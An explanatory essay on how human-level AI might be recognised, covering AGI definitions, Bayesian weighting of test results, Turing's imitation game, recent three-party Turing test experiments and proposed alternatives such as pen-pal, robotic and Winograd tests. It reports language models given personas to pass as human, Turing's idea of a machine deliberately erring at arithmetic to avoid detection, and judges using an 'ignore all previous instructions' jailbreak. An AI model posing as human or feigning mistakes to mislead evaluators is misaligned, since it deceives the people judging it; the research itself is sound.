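# Recognising human-level AI by conversation or by its part in society

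## What human-level AI means and what a test of it can show

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across the broad range of human abilities. It is more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition or test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for machines that rival the human brain and could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, one of Burnell's co-authors at Google DeepMind, coined the same phrase independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

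Today's candidates for human-level AI are mostly language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Developers also run language models as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, files or code.

The definition of AGI has financial consequences. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI and a panel of experts verifies the declaration. *Scientific American* noted in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) that how the panel would decide was an open question. Leaders of OpenAI and Nvidia said in September 2026 that AGI was here, but the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*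 (2026) that they gave no definition, test or threshold.

There are two broad places to look for an answer. A conversational test judges a system only by what it says in dialogue. The best known is the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. A societal criterion judges a system by the roles it fills among people, such as friend, researcher or employee. Does taking part in society give stronger evidence of human-level ability than conversation does? (Whether such a system would be conscious is a separate question, although many people now run the two together, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told George Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).)

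### Three readings of "human-level"

The definition leaves open which people a system has to match. One answer is a typical adult, though some versions of this standard are stricter than others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. Following the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, it divides mental ability into ten parts, each worth 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The adult in this definition is not very typical, though, because a full score requires high proficiency in all ten parts, which a college degree doesn't guarantee.

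Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a broader group, a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Both would do the same tasks under the same conditions, to show where the system ranks among those adults in each of ten mental faculties. A system above the median in all ten would, they write, match at least half the sample. Fewer than half of the people in the sample would meet that standard themselves, since someone who reasons well may have a poor memory.

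A stricter reading uses experts in most fields as the yardstick. Google DeepMind's 2023 scale compares a system with skilled adults across most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the levels: a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. If the skilled adults for a legal task are lawyers, then even the Competent level is beyond any individual, because nobody is at once a middling lawyer, accountant and translator. The scale also rates breadth separately from performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were, in Musser's description, barely articulate but general. Breadth itself comes in degrees, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel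 criticise the DeepMind scale for allowing only "narrow" and "general", and propose five grades instead.

The remaining reading of "human-level" covers the whole range of paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in a survey of definitions by the evaluation group METR, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically pointless. They distinguish it from AGI because paid work includes physical tasks, which their definition of AGI leaves out, and draws on specialised know-how that a well-educated adult need not have.

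The choice of definition can settle whether a system counts as human-level before any test is run. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of measurement applied, only task performance supported the claim. Measures based on levels of capability, human psychological tests or efficiency in learning new skills did not support it, and the economic measures gave no verdict without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the exact results should be treated with some caution, but the diagnosis seems right. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open at least three choices: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions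 of access and effort.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call "human-level" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. The charge of vagueness is the most damaging. Suppose someone lists all the types of mental task, gives each a weight, measures a system on all of them and combines the results into one number. Someone else could choose equally plausible weights and get a very different number. This matters less with people, because human abilities come in familiar combinations. AI systems can be better than human experts at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others, so their totals depend heavily on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their own total can mislead. A system could score 90% while scoring zero on storing long-term memories, a kind of amnesia that would cripple it in practice. They therefore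 advise publishing the whole profile of scores.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general, so matching it cannot make a machine general. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but a weaker one to "human-level", because that term compares a machine with the human range of abilities, however uneven that range may be.

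The societal criteria test different senses of "human-level". Typical adults can be good friends, while scientific discoveries take experts, and holding one job shows little about a system's ability to do others. A system could meet any one of these criteria without showing that it is human-level in the other senses.

### Definition, criterion and evidence

A definition states what a thing is. A criterion is an observable standard people adopt for deciding whether the thing is present, and evidence is anything that makes its presence more or less likely. Influenza, for example, is defined as infection with a certain virus. A doctor may use a laboratory test as the criterion, and a cough is evidence of infection.

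Someone can have evidence that AI has reached a certain level without being able to define that level. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he cannot give necessary and sufficient conditions for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but that certain things an AI could do would make him say it had arrived. For human-level AI, a necessary condition is one that every human-level system meets, and a sufficient condition is one that only human-level systems meet. A criterion that was both would sort every system correctly, but no existing test comes close. Each test can produce a false pass, where a system meets the criterion without having human-level ability, or a false fail, where a system has the ability but does not meet the criterion.

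Chess is the classic example of a test that a machine can pass without having human-level intelligence. *What is AGI?*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls that Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Chess computers went on to beat the best players but could do nothing else. Newell and colleagues had allowed that there might be a simple, effective trick that was as different from human thinking as the wheel is from the human leg, but they saw no sign of one. Profit can also be a misleading test. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered counting as AGI any AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, to which Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a narrow technology like the iPhone can bring in billions without being generally intelligent.

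The philosopher Tim Maudlin describes a more extreme case in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In principle, a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible typed input could handle any task done through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin answers the objection that such a table would be larger than the visible universe by saying that his point is conceptual. He is right, and the example shows that good typed answers are not sufficient for intelligence. It is a much weaker objection to treating them as evidence of intelligence. No one will ever meet such a table, so its possibility hardly changes what to conclude from a good conversation. A buildable system that gave good answers without the ability behind them would change that conclusion. Maudlin thinks language models are such systems, but that is what is in dispute.

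False fails get less attention. MIRI considers a test made of vocational exams for a long list of economically important jobs and doubts that any single human could pass them all, although an unusually able person with a lifetime to learn each skill might. A test that every human fails is a strange measure of human level, at least if that means the level of a typical adult. Odd mistakes also lead to false fails. An image classifier may take a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, and critics have treated such errors as proof that the system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Likewise, they argue that a machine's high score on an IQ test does not show that it has broad ability.

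Pei Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, offers an explanation of why IQ tests work tolerably for people but badly for machines. Wang distinguishes skill, which is how well a system solves problems at a given time, from how fast that skill improves with experience, and thinks the second is closer to what people mean by intelligence. Human beings start life with roughly similar abilities, so adults with more skill have usually learned faster, and a test of skill is also a rough test of learning speed. Computers have no common starting point, so a program can be very skilled because its makers put the skill there, even if it does not improve with experience at all. Wang concludes that each test contributes some evidence but none can settle the matter, so people will have to rely on many.

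### Ability and use

A system's ability is what it could do if given the chance, while its use is what people let it do or pay it to do. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had to consider this difference when he proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI. According to MIRI, he first required programs to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. He later decided to ask only whether the capability to automate those jobs existed, not whether anyone had automated them, partly because many of today's jobs will vanish anyway, as making buggy whips did. Google DeepMind's scale is also based on ability rather than use. One of its six principles, as listed by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment".

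A fully capable system may never get a job because the law reserves it for licensed humans or because customers prefer a person. Anyone who judged the system by use alone would wrongly fail it. A system can also be used beyond its ability, as when a firm adopts a poor one because it is cheap.

Still, ability is harder to observe than use, and a short laboratory test can miss much of it. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, and they insist that tests of mental faculties are no substitute for trying a system on the actual work. A societal criterion has the advantage here, since someone who watches a system in a role for months sees its habits as well as its best performance. But the observer must then infer ability from use, which also depends on law, cost and taste.

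### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the exact weight of a test result. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system is human-level, divided by the probability of that result if it is not. If a human-level system would pass a hypothetical test 95% of the time and a lesser system 5% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19. An observer who began with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, should move to odds of 19 to 9, a probability of about 68%.

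Now suppose that developers train lesser systems for this test until they pass it half the time. The ratio for a pass falls to 95/50, or 1.9, and after seeing a pass the same observer puts the probability that the system is human-level at only about 17%. A pass is now weaker evidence because more systems without the ability can pass, even though human-level systems do no worse than before and a judge might read the same answers.

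Training for the test weakens a failure as evidence much less than it weakens a pass. A failure divided the odds that a system is human-level by 19 before the training and still divides them by 10 afterwards, because a human-level system fails 5% of the time and a lesser one now fails 50%. A test that everyone trains for is therefore still quite a good way of ruling systems out.

Maudlin gives the example of fruit in a grocery store, where a quick look is enough to tell that something grew on a tree. A shopper who knew that many people had spent a lot of time making things that look like fruit would be right to stop trusting a quick look. This is why Burnell and colleagues want test questions held back from developers, and why Hendrycks and colleagues, who say that companies sometimes train on material very close to the tests, recommend rewording the questions. The example also helps clarify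 the complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, on Gary Marcus's site, that success on benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, does not entail general intelligence. The complaint is correct, but success may still be evidence, and how strong that evidence is depends on how often lesser systems succeed. Lesser systems range from crude chatbots to systems that fall just short of human level, which will pass far more often.

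The same arithmetic applies to roles in society, though the balance of false passes and false fails is likely to differ. Imagine a responsible job that people would give to a human-level system only 20% of the time, because of law or distrust, and that a lesser system would manage to get and keep 1% of the time. A system's absence from the job would reduce the odds that it is human-level by only about a fifth, while its success in the job would multiply them by 20. A societal criterion can therefore produce many false fails and still give strong evidence when a system meets it. But the 1% is made up, and the strength of that evidence depends on it. If a lonely person will accept a very limited system as a friend, or an employer will settle for a cheap and mediocre one, lesser systems will often fill those roles, and success in them will be no better evidence than passing a conversational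 test that developers have trained for.

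## The Turing test and how machines have done on it

### Turing's imitation game

The Turing test grew out of a game for three people, which the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and questions both to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Both reply by typewriter or teleprinter so that their voices don't identify them. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

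Most researchers today drop the man and the woman of Turing's original game and have a person and a machine both claim to be human. A judge who guesses at random will take the machine for the person half the time, so 50% is the natural standard. Turing's standard was slightly different, because he compared the machine with the man in the original game. If interrogators mistook the man for the woman in 30% of games, a machine that fooled them in 30% would have done as well as he did.

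Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He was guessing what machines would do by about 2000, but people have often mistaken the matching 30% error rate for a pass mark.

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and wanted to replace it with one he could state clearly. He saw that answering it by how people ordinarily use the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. He chose typed questions and answers because they separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions or a man for losing a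 race against an aeroplane.

Within those limits, the interrogator can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a chess problem, a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the player declines, claiming no talent for poetry) and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The player takes about 30 seconds over the sum and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't point out the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

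The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions. Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Oral examiners ask such questions to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. A machine that had merely stored a sonnet couldn't answer the second question.

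Turing accepted that a machine could think and still lose the game, because its thinking might be very different from a person's. A man pretending to be a machine would similarly lose because of his slow arithmetic. Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine did play well. He was therefore treating success as a sufficient condition for thinking, but not a necessary one.

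### Why talk might be enough

In *Can Machines Think?* (2004, first published in 1985), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people underestimate by orders of magnitude how much the test demands. One of his examples, borrowed from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a sentence about a committee that denied a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. A listener who knows something about committees and parades will take "they" to mean the group. If the sentence says "feared" instead of "advocated", "they" means the committee, although the grammar is the same. Unrestricted conversation is full of such sentences, and the judge chooses the subject, so a builder cannot equip a machine in advance with only the knowledge it will need. Dennett concluded that nothing could pass the test fairly without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things, and he thought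 it unlikely that any computer would ever pass.

On this view, a conversation is a quick probe of abilities that the judge never examines directly. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which lets everyone see whether the ball went in. In *Turing Tests*, a message to an early AI mailing list, Oscar Firschein (1986) reported Dennett's conclusions that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions were everywhere.

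Maudlin's look-up table threatens this argument. In an older version by the philosopher Ned Block, the table holds the replies that a fictional Aunt Bertha would give in an hour's conversation. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts the logical point but calculates how long a conversation must be to rule out such a machine in practice.

The number of possible conversations doubles with every extra bit of information in them, and a table of memorised replies has to grow just as fast. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits and generously rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. Even a table that large could cover conversations of only about 670 bits, because 2⁶⁷⁰ is roughly 10²⁰⁰. English carries around one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 670 characters, or 140 words. A conversation of less than a minute is therefore long enough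 to expose a machine that relies on memorised replies.

A machine might also get lucky in a few conversations. Shieber supposes that a system has a general capacity for sensible conversation if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations, and that judges try it on *k* of them chosen at random. The probability that a system without this capacity will nevertheless succeed in more than three-quarters of the sample is then less than

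e^(−k/16)

which comes to about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The calculation disposes of luck and memorisation as explanations of a pass. It does not dispose of a system that works in some third way, neither by storing replies nor with anything like a person's breadth of ability. It also assumes that the judges sample the whole space of possible conversations, and real judges do nothing of the kind.

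### From ELIZA to language models

For decades the results were poor. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, followed simple rules, often turning the user's statements back into questions as a psychotherapist might. Some users still believed it understood them. The Loebner Prize, a contest that began in 1991, gave an award to the best entry each year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the builders were aiming only at that minor award, and even unsubtle questions were enough to expose their programs. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and its ignorance. The organisers declared that it had passed because it had exceeded the 30% in Turing's forecast.

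Language models did much better than earlier programs. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) gave each judge five minutes with a single partner, either a person or a machine. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time. They identified real people as human more often than either, so the 54% does not mean that GPT-4 was indistinguishable from a person. Such scores also depend on how readily judges call any partner human.

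Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, removed that problem by going back to three parties and making the judge choose. They preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on record before collecting the data. They ran the experiment separately on 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays members of the public to take part in research. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the judge said which was the person, how confident they were, and why they had chosen that one. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length so that judges could not identify it by instant replies. The analysis covered 1,023 games with a median of eight messages each.

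The machines were ELIZA and three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In the basic condition, the researchers told a language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and they gave it recent news and other facts that human players would know. In the persona condition, they also told it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

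| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Any machine would pass if judges guessed at random, so the experiment included ELIZA as a check. Judges identified ELIZA as the machine in more than three-quarters of its games, so most of them were making some effort. Both models with the persona passed in both populations.

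The evidence that GPT-4.5 passed is much stronger than the evidence that LLaMa did. GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups, whereas LLaMa's 45% among undergraduates counts as a pass only because the sample of 108 games is too small to distinguish it from 50%. By the usual formula for a margin of error, LLaMa's true rate could be as low as about 36%. Without the persona, both models clearly failed with the undergraduates, and their scores on Prolific were not significantly different from 50%.

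### What the judges were looking for

The judges mostly chatted instead of conducting the kind of examination Turing had imagined. They made small talk about the other player's day, job or personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen also sorted the judges' reasons for their verdicts. The largest group (27%) concerned style of language, such as a typo or an expression that seemed human, and the next largest (23%) concerned the flow of the conversation. Some judges could say only that one player felt right.

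These habits were not very effective. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models are trained on so many descriptions of things like being in love or feeling the wind. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, that can make a language model drop its role. They were also more accurate than usual when they picked a player as the human for not knowing something, since ignorance is now more typical of humans than of models. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the research, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, rather than by displaying knowledge. Turing anticipated this with his example of a wrong sum.

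GPT-4o and ELIZA, at the low end of the table, had almost the same win rate, although GPT-4o can explain a proof or translate a contract and ELIZA can do neither. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it did not behave like the AI they knew, and one thought an AI would not be so rude. A test that ranks GPT-4o level with a rule-based program from the 1960s is a poor measure of intelligence. The results make better sense as Jones and Bergen interpret them, as a measure of how well a player fits the judge's idea of a person and avoids the judge's idea of a machine.

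That interpretation also explains how a machine can score above 50%. A perfect copy of a human player would score 50%, because the judge would have no way to tell the two apart. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so judges chose it over a real person almost three times out of four. In one sense this means that the two were distinguishable, since a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. It doesn't mean that GPT-4.5 was more human than the person, or cleverer.

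Jones and Bergen reply that human players also differ in how human they seem, so one real person might regularly beat another at the game. That is a reasonable defence of calling 73% a pass. They add that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the result, because every AI system needs some instructions and a developer could train the same manner into a model permanently. They are right that the performance was the machine's own. But the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without giving it any new knowledge or reasoning ability. Although the models could play a suitable persona when given one, they could not work out which persona to adopt, even though they had been told they were in a Turing test. Working that out is arguably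 part of the social understanding that the test was supposed to reveal.

### Longer tests and other designs

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a further preregistered experiment with 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. In 396 games with 205 Prolific participants, GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Players exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before, but the extra time did not help judges spot the language models. GPT-5's margin over 50% was on the edge of statistical significance, so the safe conclusion is that judges did no better than chance. GPT-5, released in 2025, is the newest model in these experiments, so the results are a minimum for what current systems could do with similar instructions.

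Other researchers have found nearly the opposite. One team ran a three-player test of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than any in the table, and tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely than previous teams had. Interrogators could take as long as they liked, and only one participant misidentified the model. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time in earlier three-party tests of older language models.

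Differences between the models and in their instructions are at least as likely as the time limit to explain the different results. GPT-4o, the nearest relative of GPT-4-Turbo in the table, lost about four games in five when it had five minutes and no persona. The 15-minute experiment also counts against the time limit as the explanation, at least for conversations of moderate length, although it does not show what a determined judge would discover in several hours. The two findings are compatible if a pass applies only to a particular model with particular instructions and particular judges, rather than to language models in general.

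In a group conversation, a participant has to judge when to speak as well as what to say. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into online rooms of four for three-minute chats. Nobody knew how many of the others were human, and afterwards every participant, human or machine, had to name the humans in the room. The people's accuracy was 72% and the machines' was 47%.

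How impressive the 72% is depends on how the researchers counted. Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer was correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else, which a guesser would manage one time in eight. They also report that half of the players whom people labelled human were machines. If the 72% refers to labels for individual players, it is much less impressive. People would have mislabelled as many machines as they correctly labelled humans, so a judge who called everybody a machine would also have scored 72%.

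The clues were mostly superficial. The people wrote about five words per message, and the machines wrote more than three times as many. The machines also sent several times as many messages, and the people made about twice as many spelling mistakes. The models were all small ones that anyone can download, with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and 13 of the 17 people worked in computing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the best systems, but it does show that a fluent machine can still be recognisable because it writes too much.

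### A pass as evidence

William Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) identifies three positions on these results. Some people believe that language models have passed the Turing test and therefore show signs of intelligence, some that they have passed but are not intelligent, and some that they have not passed. The disagreement over whether they have passed is largely about the rules. Several models have passed under the rules most researchers use, with five minutes and ordinary judges. Dennett demanded an unrestricted test in which judges make good use of their freedom to ask anything, and the small talk in most of these games does not meet that standard.

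How strongly a pass suggests broad ability depends on whether the machine was designed for the test. *The flawed Turing test* imagines a machine built to track rats across a city. If it passed a Turing test, the result would be astonishing and very strong evidence of intelligence, because nothing in its design was aimed at the test. Language models fall somewhere between that machine and one trained for the test. Their developers were not trying to pass it, but learning to predict the next word of human writing is fairly close to learning to imitate human writers. Jones and Bergen also picked the persona and the two leading models after trying five sets of instructions and seven models, which is a mild form of preparing for the test.

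Passing the Turing test is now weaker evidence of human-level AI than it used to be. When the only lesser systems were programs like those in the Loebner Prize, almost none could have fooled half of a group of attentive judges, so a pass would have been powerful evidence. LLaMa-3.1-405B has now passed with undergraduates, with Prolific participants and in 15-minute games, but hardly anyone regards it as human-level. GPT-5 also passed, although Hendrycks and colleagues gave it only 57% on their scale of general ability.

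Suppose a human-level system with a good persona would pass 95% of the time and a modern language model short of human level would pass 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, so an observer who gave a system a 10% chance of being human-level should raise that to about 12% after it passes. The 80% is an assumption, but the ratio stays small for any figure near it.

A failure is not very informative either, unless the machine has had a fair chance to imitate a person. We can learn almost nothing about what GPT-4o can do from its score without a persona. Losing also doesn't show that a player lacks human-level ability, since the people who played against GPT-4.5 with its persona lost 73% of their games.

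More skilled judges would not necessarily make the test better evidence of ability. A successful jailbreak shows that the other player is a language model, but not that it is less capable than a person. If the same trick exposes human-level and lesser systems equally often, it lowers both pass rates by the same proportion and leaves the likelihood ratio of a pass unchanged. The ratio rises only if judges set tasks that a human-level system could do and a lesser one could not. In most of these games, judges instead asked about the other player's day.

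## What a conversation leaves out, and the tests proposed to repair it

A judge in a Turing test sees only typed answers, usually for only a few minutes. Critics also complain that fluent talk can hide shallow understanding, that developers can build a system specially for the test, and that a machine can produce the right behaviour by the wrong process. The last two complaints matter most for comparing conversation with a role in society, because they apply to friendships and jobs too.

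### A pen pal for life

In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001) thinks the real Turing test was always a pen-pal test, not a game lasting a few minutes. The machine must be able to correspond with many people, for a lifetime if necessary, without any of them being able to tell it from a human pen pal. He considers fooling 70% of people once scientifically meaningless, because it doesn't show that the machine can keep going.

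Harnad also imagined a version of the test that would take less than a lifetime. In his draft of a story called "The Turing Test", a program wins a prize by exchanging personal emails almost daily with 100 people for a year without arousing suspicion. Twelve of them drop out, but only because they have quarrelled with the program, and one woman falls in love with it.

A year of letters can cover far more than the five-minute chats that Jones and Bergen studied. A correspondent may notice that a pen pal has forgotten a death in the family, or has named a different city as its childhood home than it did before. A system with no long-term memory would quickly fail such a test, unless its makers let it reread all the earlier letters before each reply.

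The extra time helps only if the correspondents use it to ask difficult questions. The people in Harnad's story don't know that they are judges, so they have no reason to do so, and a year of small talk may reveal little more than an afternoon of it. The test is also still entirely verbal.

### Eyes, hands and a kitchen

Harnad points out that someone could enclose a photograph with a letter and ask about the blue object in it, a question that a computer handling only text could not answer. Many language models now accept images, so that question no longer works, but people still do a great deal that no letter can test. To test these abilities too, Harnad (1991) proposed the Total Turing Test in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*. The candidate is a robot, which need not look human but must do everything that people can do with objects and other people, in a way that people cannot distinguish from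 a human's.

Harnad had another reason for wanting a robot. Someone who tried to learn a language from a dictionary alone would only get from one meaningless word to another, so at least some words must get their meaning from contact with things. He calls this the symbol grounding problem. He concluded that a machine without a robot's abilities probably couldn't pass even the pen-pal test, because it would have only other people's descriptions of the world to go on.

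Language models have done much better by learning from text alone than one would expect from this argument. A model can evidently learn to discuss kitchens, weather and illness at length without having encountered any of them, though whether its words mean anything to it is a separate question. Nobody has tested a model through a lifelong correspondence, and Harnad still dismisses OpenAI's GPT models as statistical completion of ungrounded text.

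The Total Turing Test, which adds physical tasks to conversation, would rarely pass a system that fell short of human level, but it would wrongly fail a great many that reached it. A system that could do any intellectual work would fail if it lacked a physical skill such as tying a shoelace. Physical ability belongs in the test if "human-level" covers all paid work, but not if it means the mental skills of a well-educated adult.

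Smaller physical tests are easier to run. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a robot should walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out how to use them. *Am I Human?* (Marcus, 2017) describes a construction challenge devised by Charles Ortiz, then at the speech-recognition company Nuance. A robot must assemble a pile of parts from spoken, written and illustrated instructions, much as a person assembles an IKEA bookcase. It also gets toy blocks and a series of open-ended requests, such as to build a house and then attach a garage, and at the end it must explain what it did.

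Ortiz thought the challenge was almost impossible to game, but a version limited to one piece of furniture would be easy to game. In 2018, engineers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had two industrial robot arms assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes. The engineers had programmed the sequence of steps, so the arms showed dexterity but no ability to follow instructions.

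Robots had become more flexible by 2025. Physical Intelligence showed one tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had not trained, although it made frequent mistakes. That October, 1X began taking orders for a home robot called NEO, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. Anyone who runs the coffee test now should therefore choose the kitchen without telling the robot's makers, and check that nobody is controlling the robot remotely. Even then, passing would be only modest evidence of human-level AI, since a robot that was good only at housework could pass.

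### Questions that detect a human upbringing

The psychologist Robert French thought that nobody needed to bring in a robot, because typed questions can already reveal a body. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, gives an exercise as an example. Press your palms together with the fingertips touching, fold down both middle fingers so that their knuckles meet, and try to part the other pairs of fingers one at a time. The ring fingers won't separate. A person can find this out in seconds, whereas a machine without hands would need a detailed theory of the muscles. (Or it could have read French's paper, as a language model may well have done.)

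Other questions, which French calls subcognitive, draw on associations that people build up without noticing. Examples include how good a name "Flugly" is for a glamorous film star or for a teddy bear, how good dry leaves are as a hiding place, and how nice a wet bath towel smells. French's interrogator puts a long list of these questions to a large sample of people and records the spread of answers. She then asks both players the same questions and identifies the human as the one whose answers are statistically closer to the sample's.

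French didn't think this power made the Turing test a good test. In a parable from *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the only flying animals on a Nordic island are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to say that a machine flies if they cannot tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail, because the test detects only flying like a Nordic seagull. Similarly, French argues, a strict Turing test detects intelligence only in people with the right upbringing. He accepts that intelligent people from other cultures, or with certain disabilities, would fail.

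He also predicted that no machine could pass without having lived a human life. In a follow-up, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, he argued that statistics about which words appear together would not be enough to pass. Language models have weakened the prediction. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared models' and people's ratings of how strongly words evoke each sense, and found moderate to strong correlations for the larger models. *Odor Map by LLM Inference of Verbal Descriptions* (2026) cites work by Kurfali in which language models could infer, to some degree, which odours people find similar.

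French's interrogator might still catch these models, because their sensory ratings were mostly higher than people's, and even a small consistent difference would identify them if her list were long enough. But this would reveal almost nothing about what the models can do, since a system that rates the smell of bath towels half a point higher than people do could still be an excellent lawyer.

### Tests of understanding

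Some researchers wanted to drop the imitation and test comprehension directly. Questions called Winograd schemas are modelled on the parade permit sentence that Dennett borrowed from Winograd, in which changing one verb changes who "they" are. In a related example from Marcus, a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam. "It" could grammatically be the ball or the table, but anyone who knows what Styrofoam is can tell which.

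Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern turned such sentences into a contest, with a $25,000 prize from Nuance. Its supporters believed a machine couldn't find the answers by searching the web. Four systems entered in 2016, and the best got 58% of 60 questions right, not far above guessing and well short of the 90% the researchers counted as a pass.

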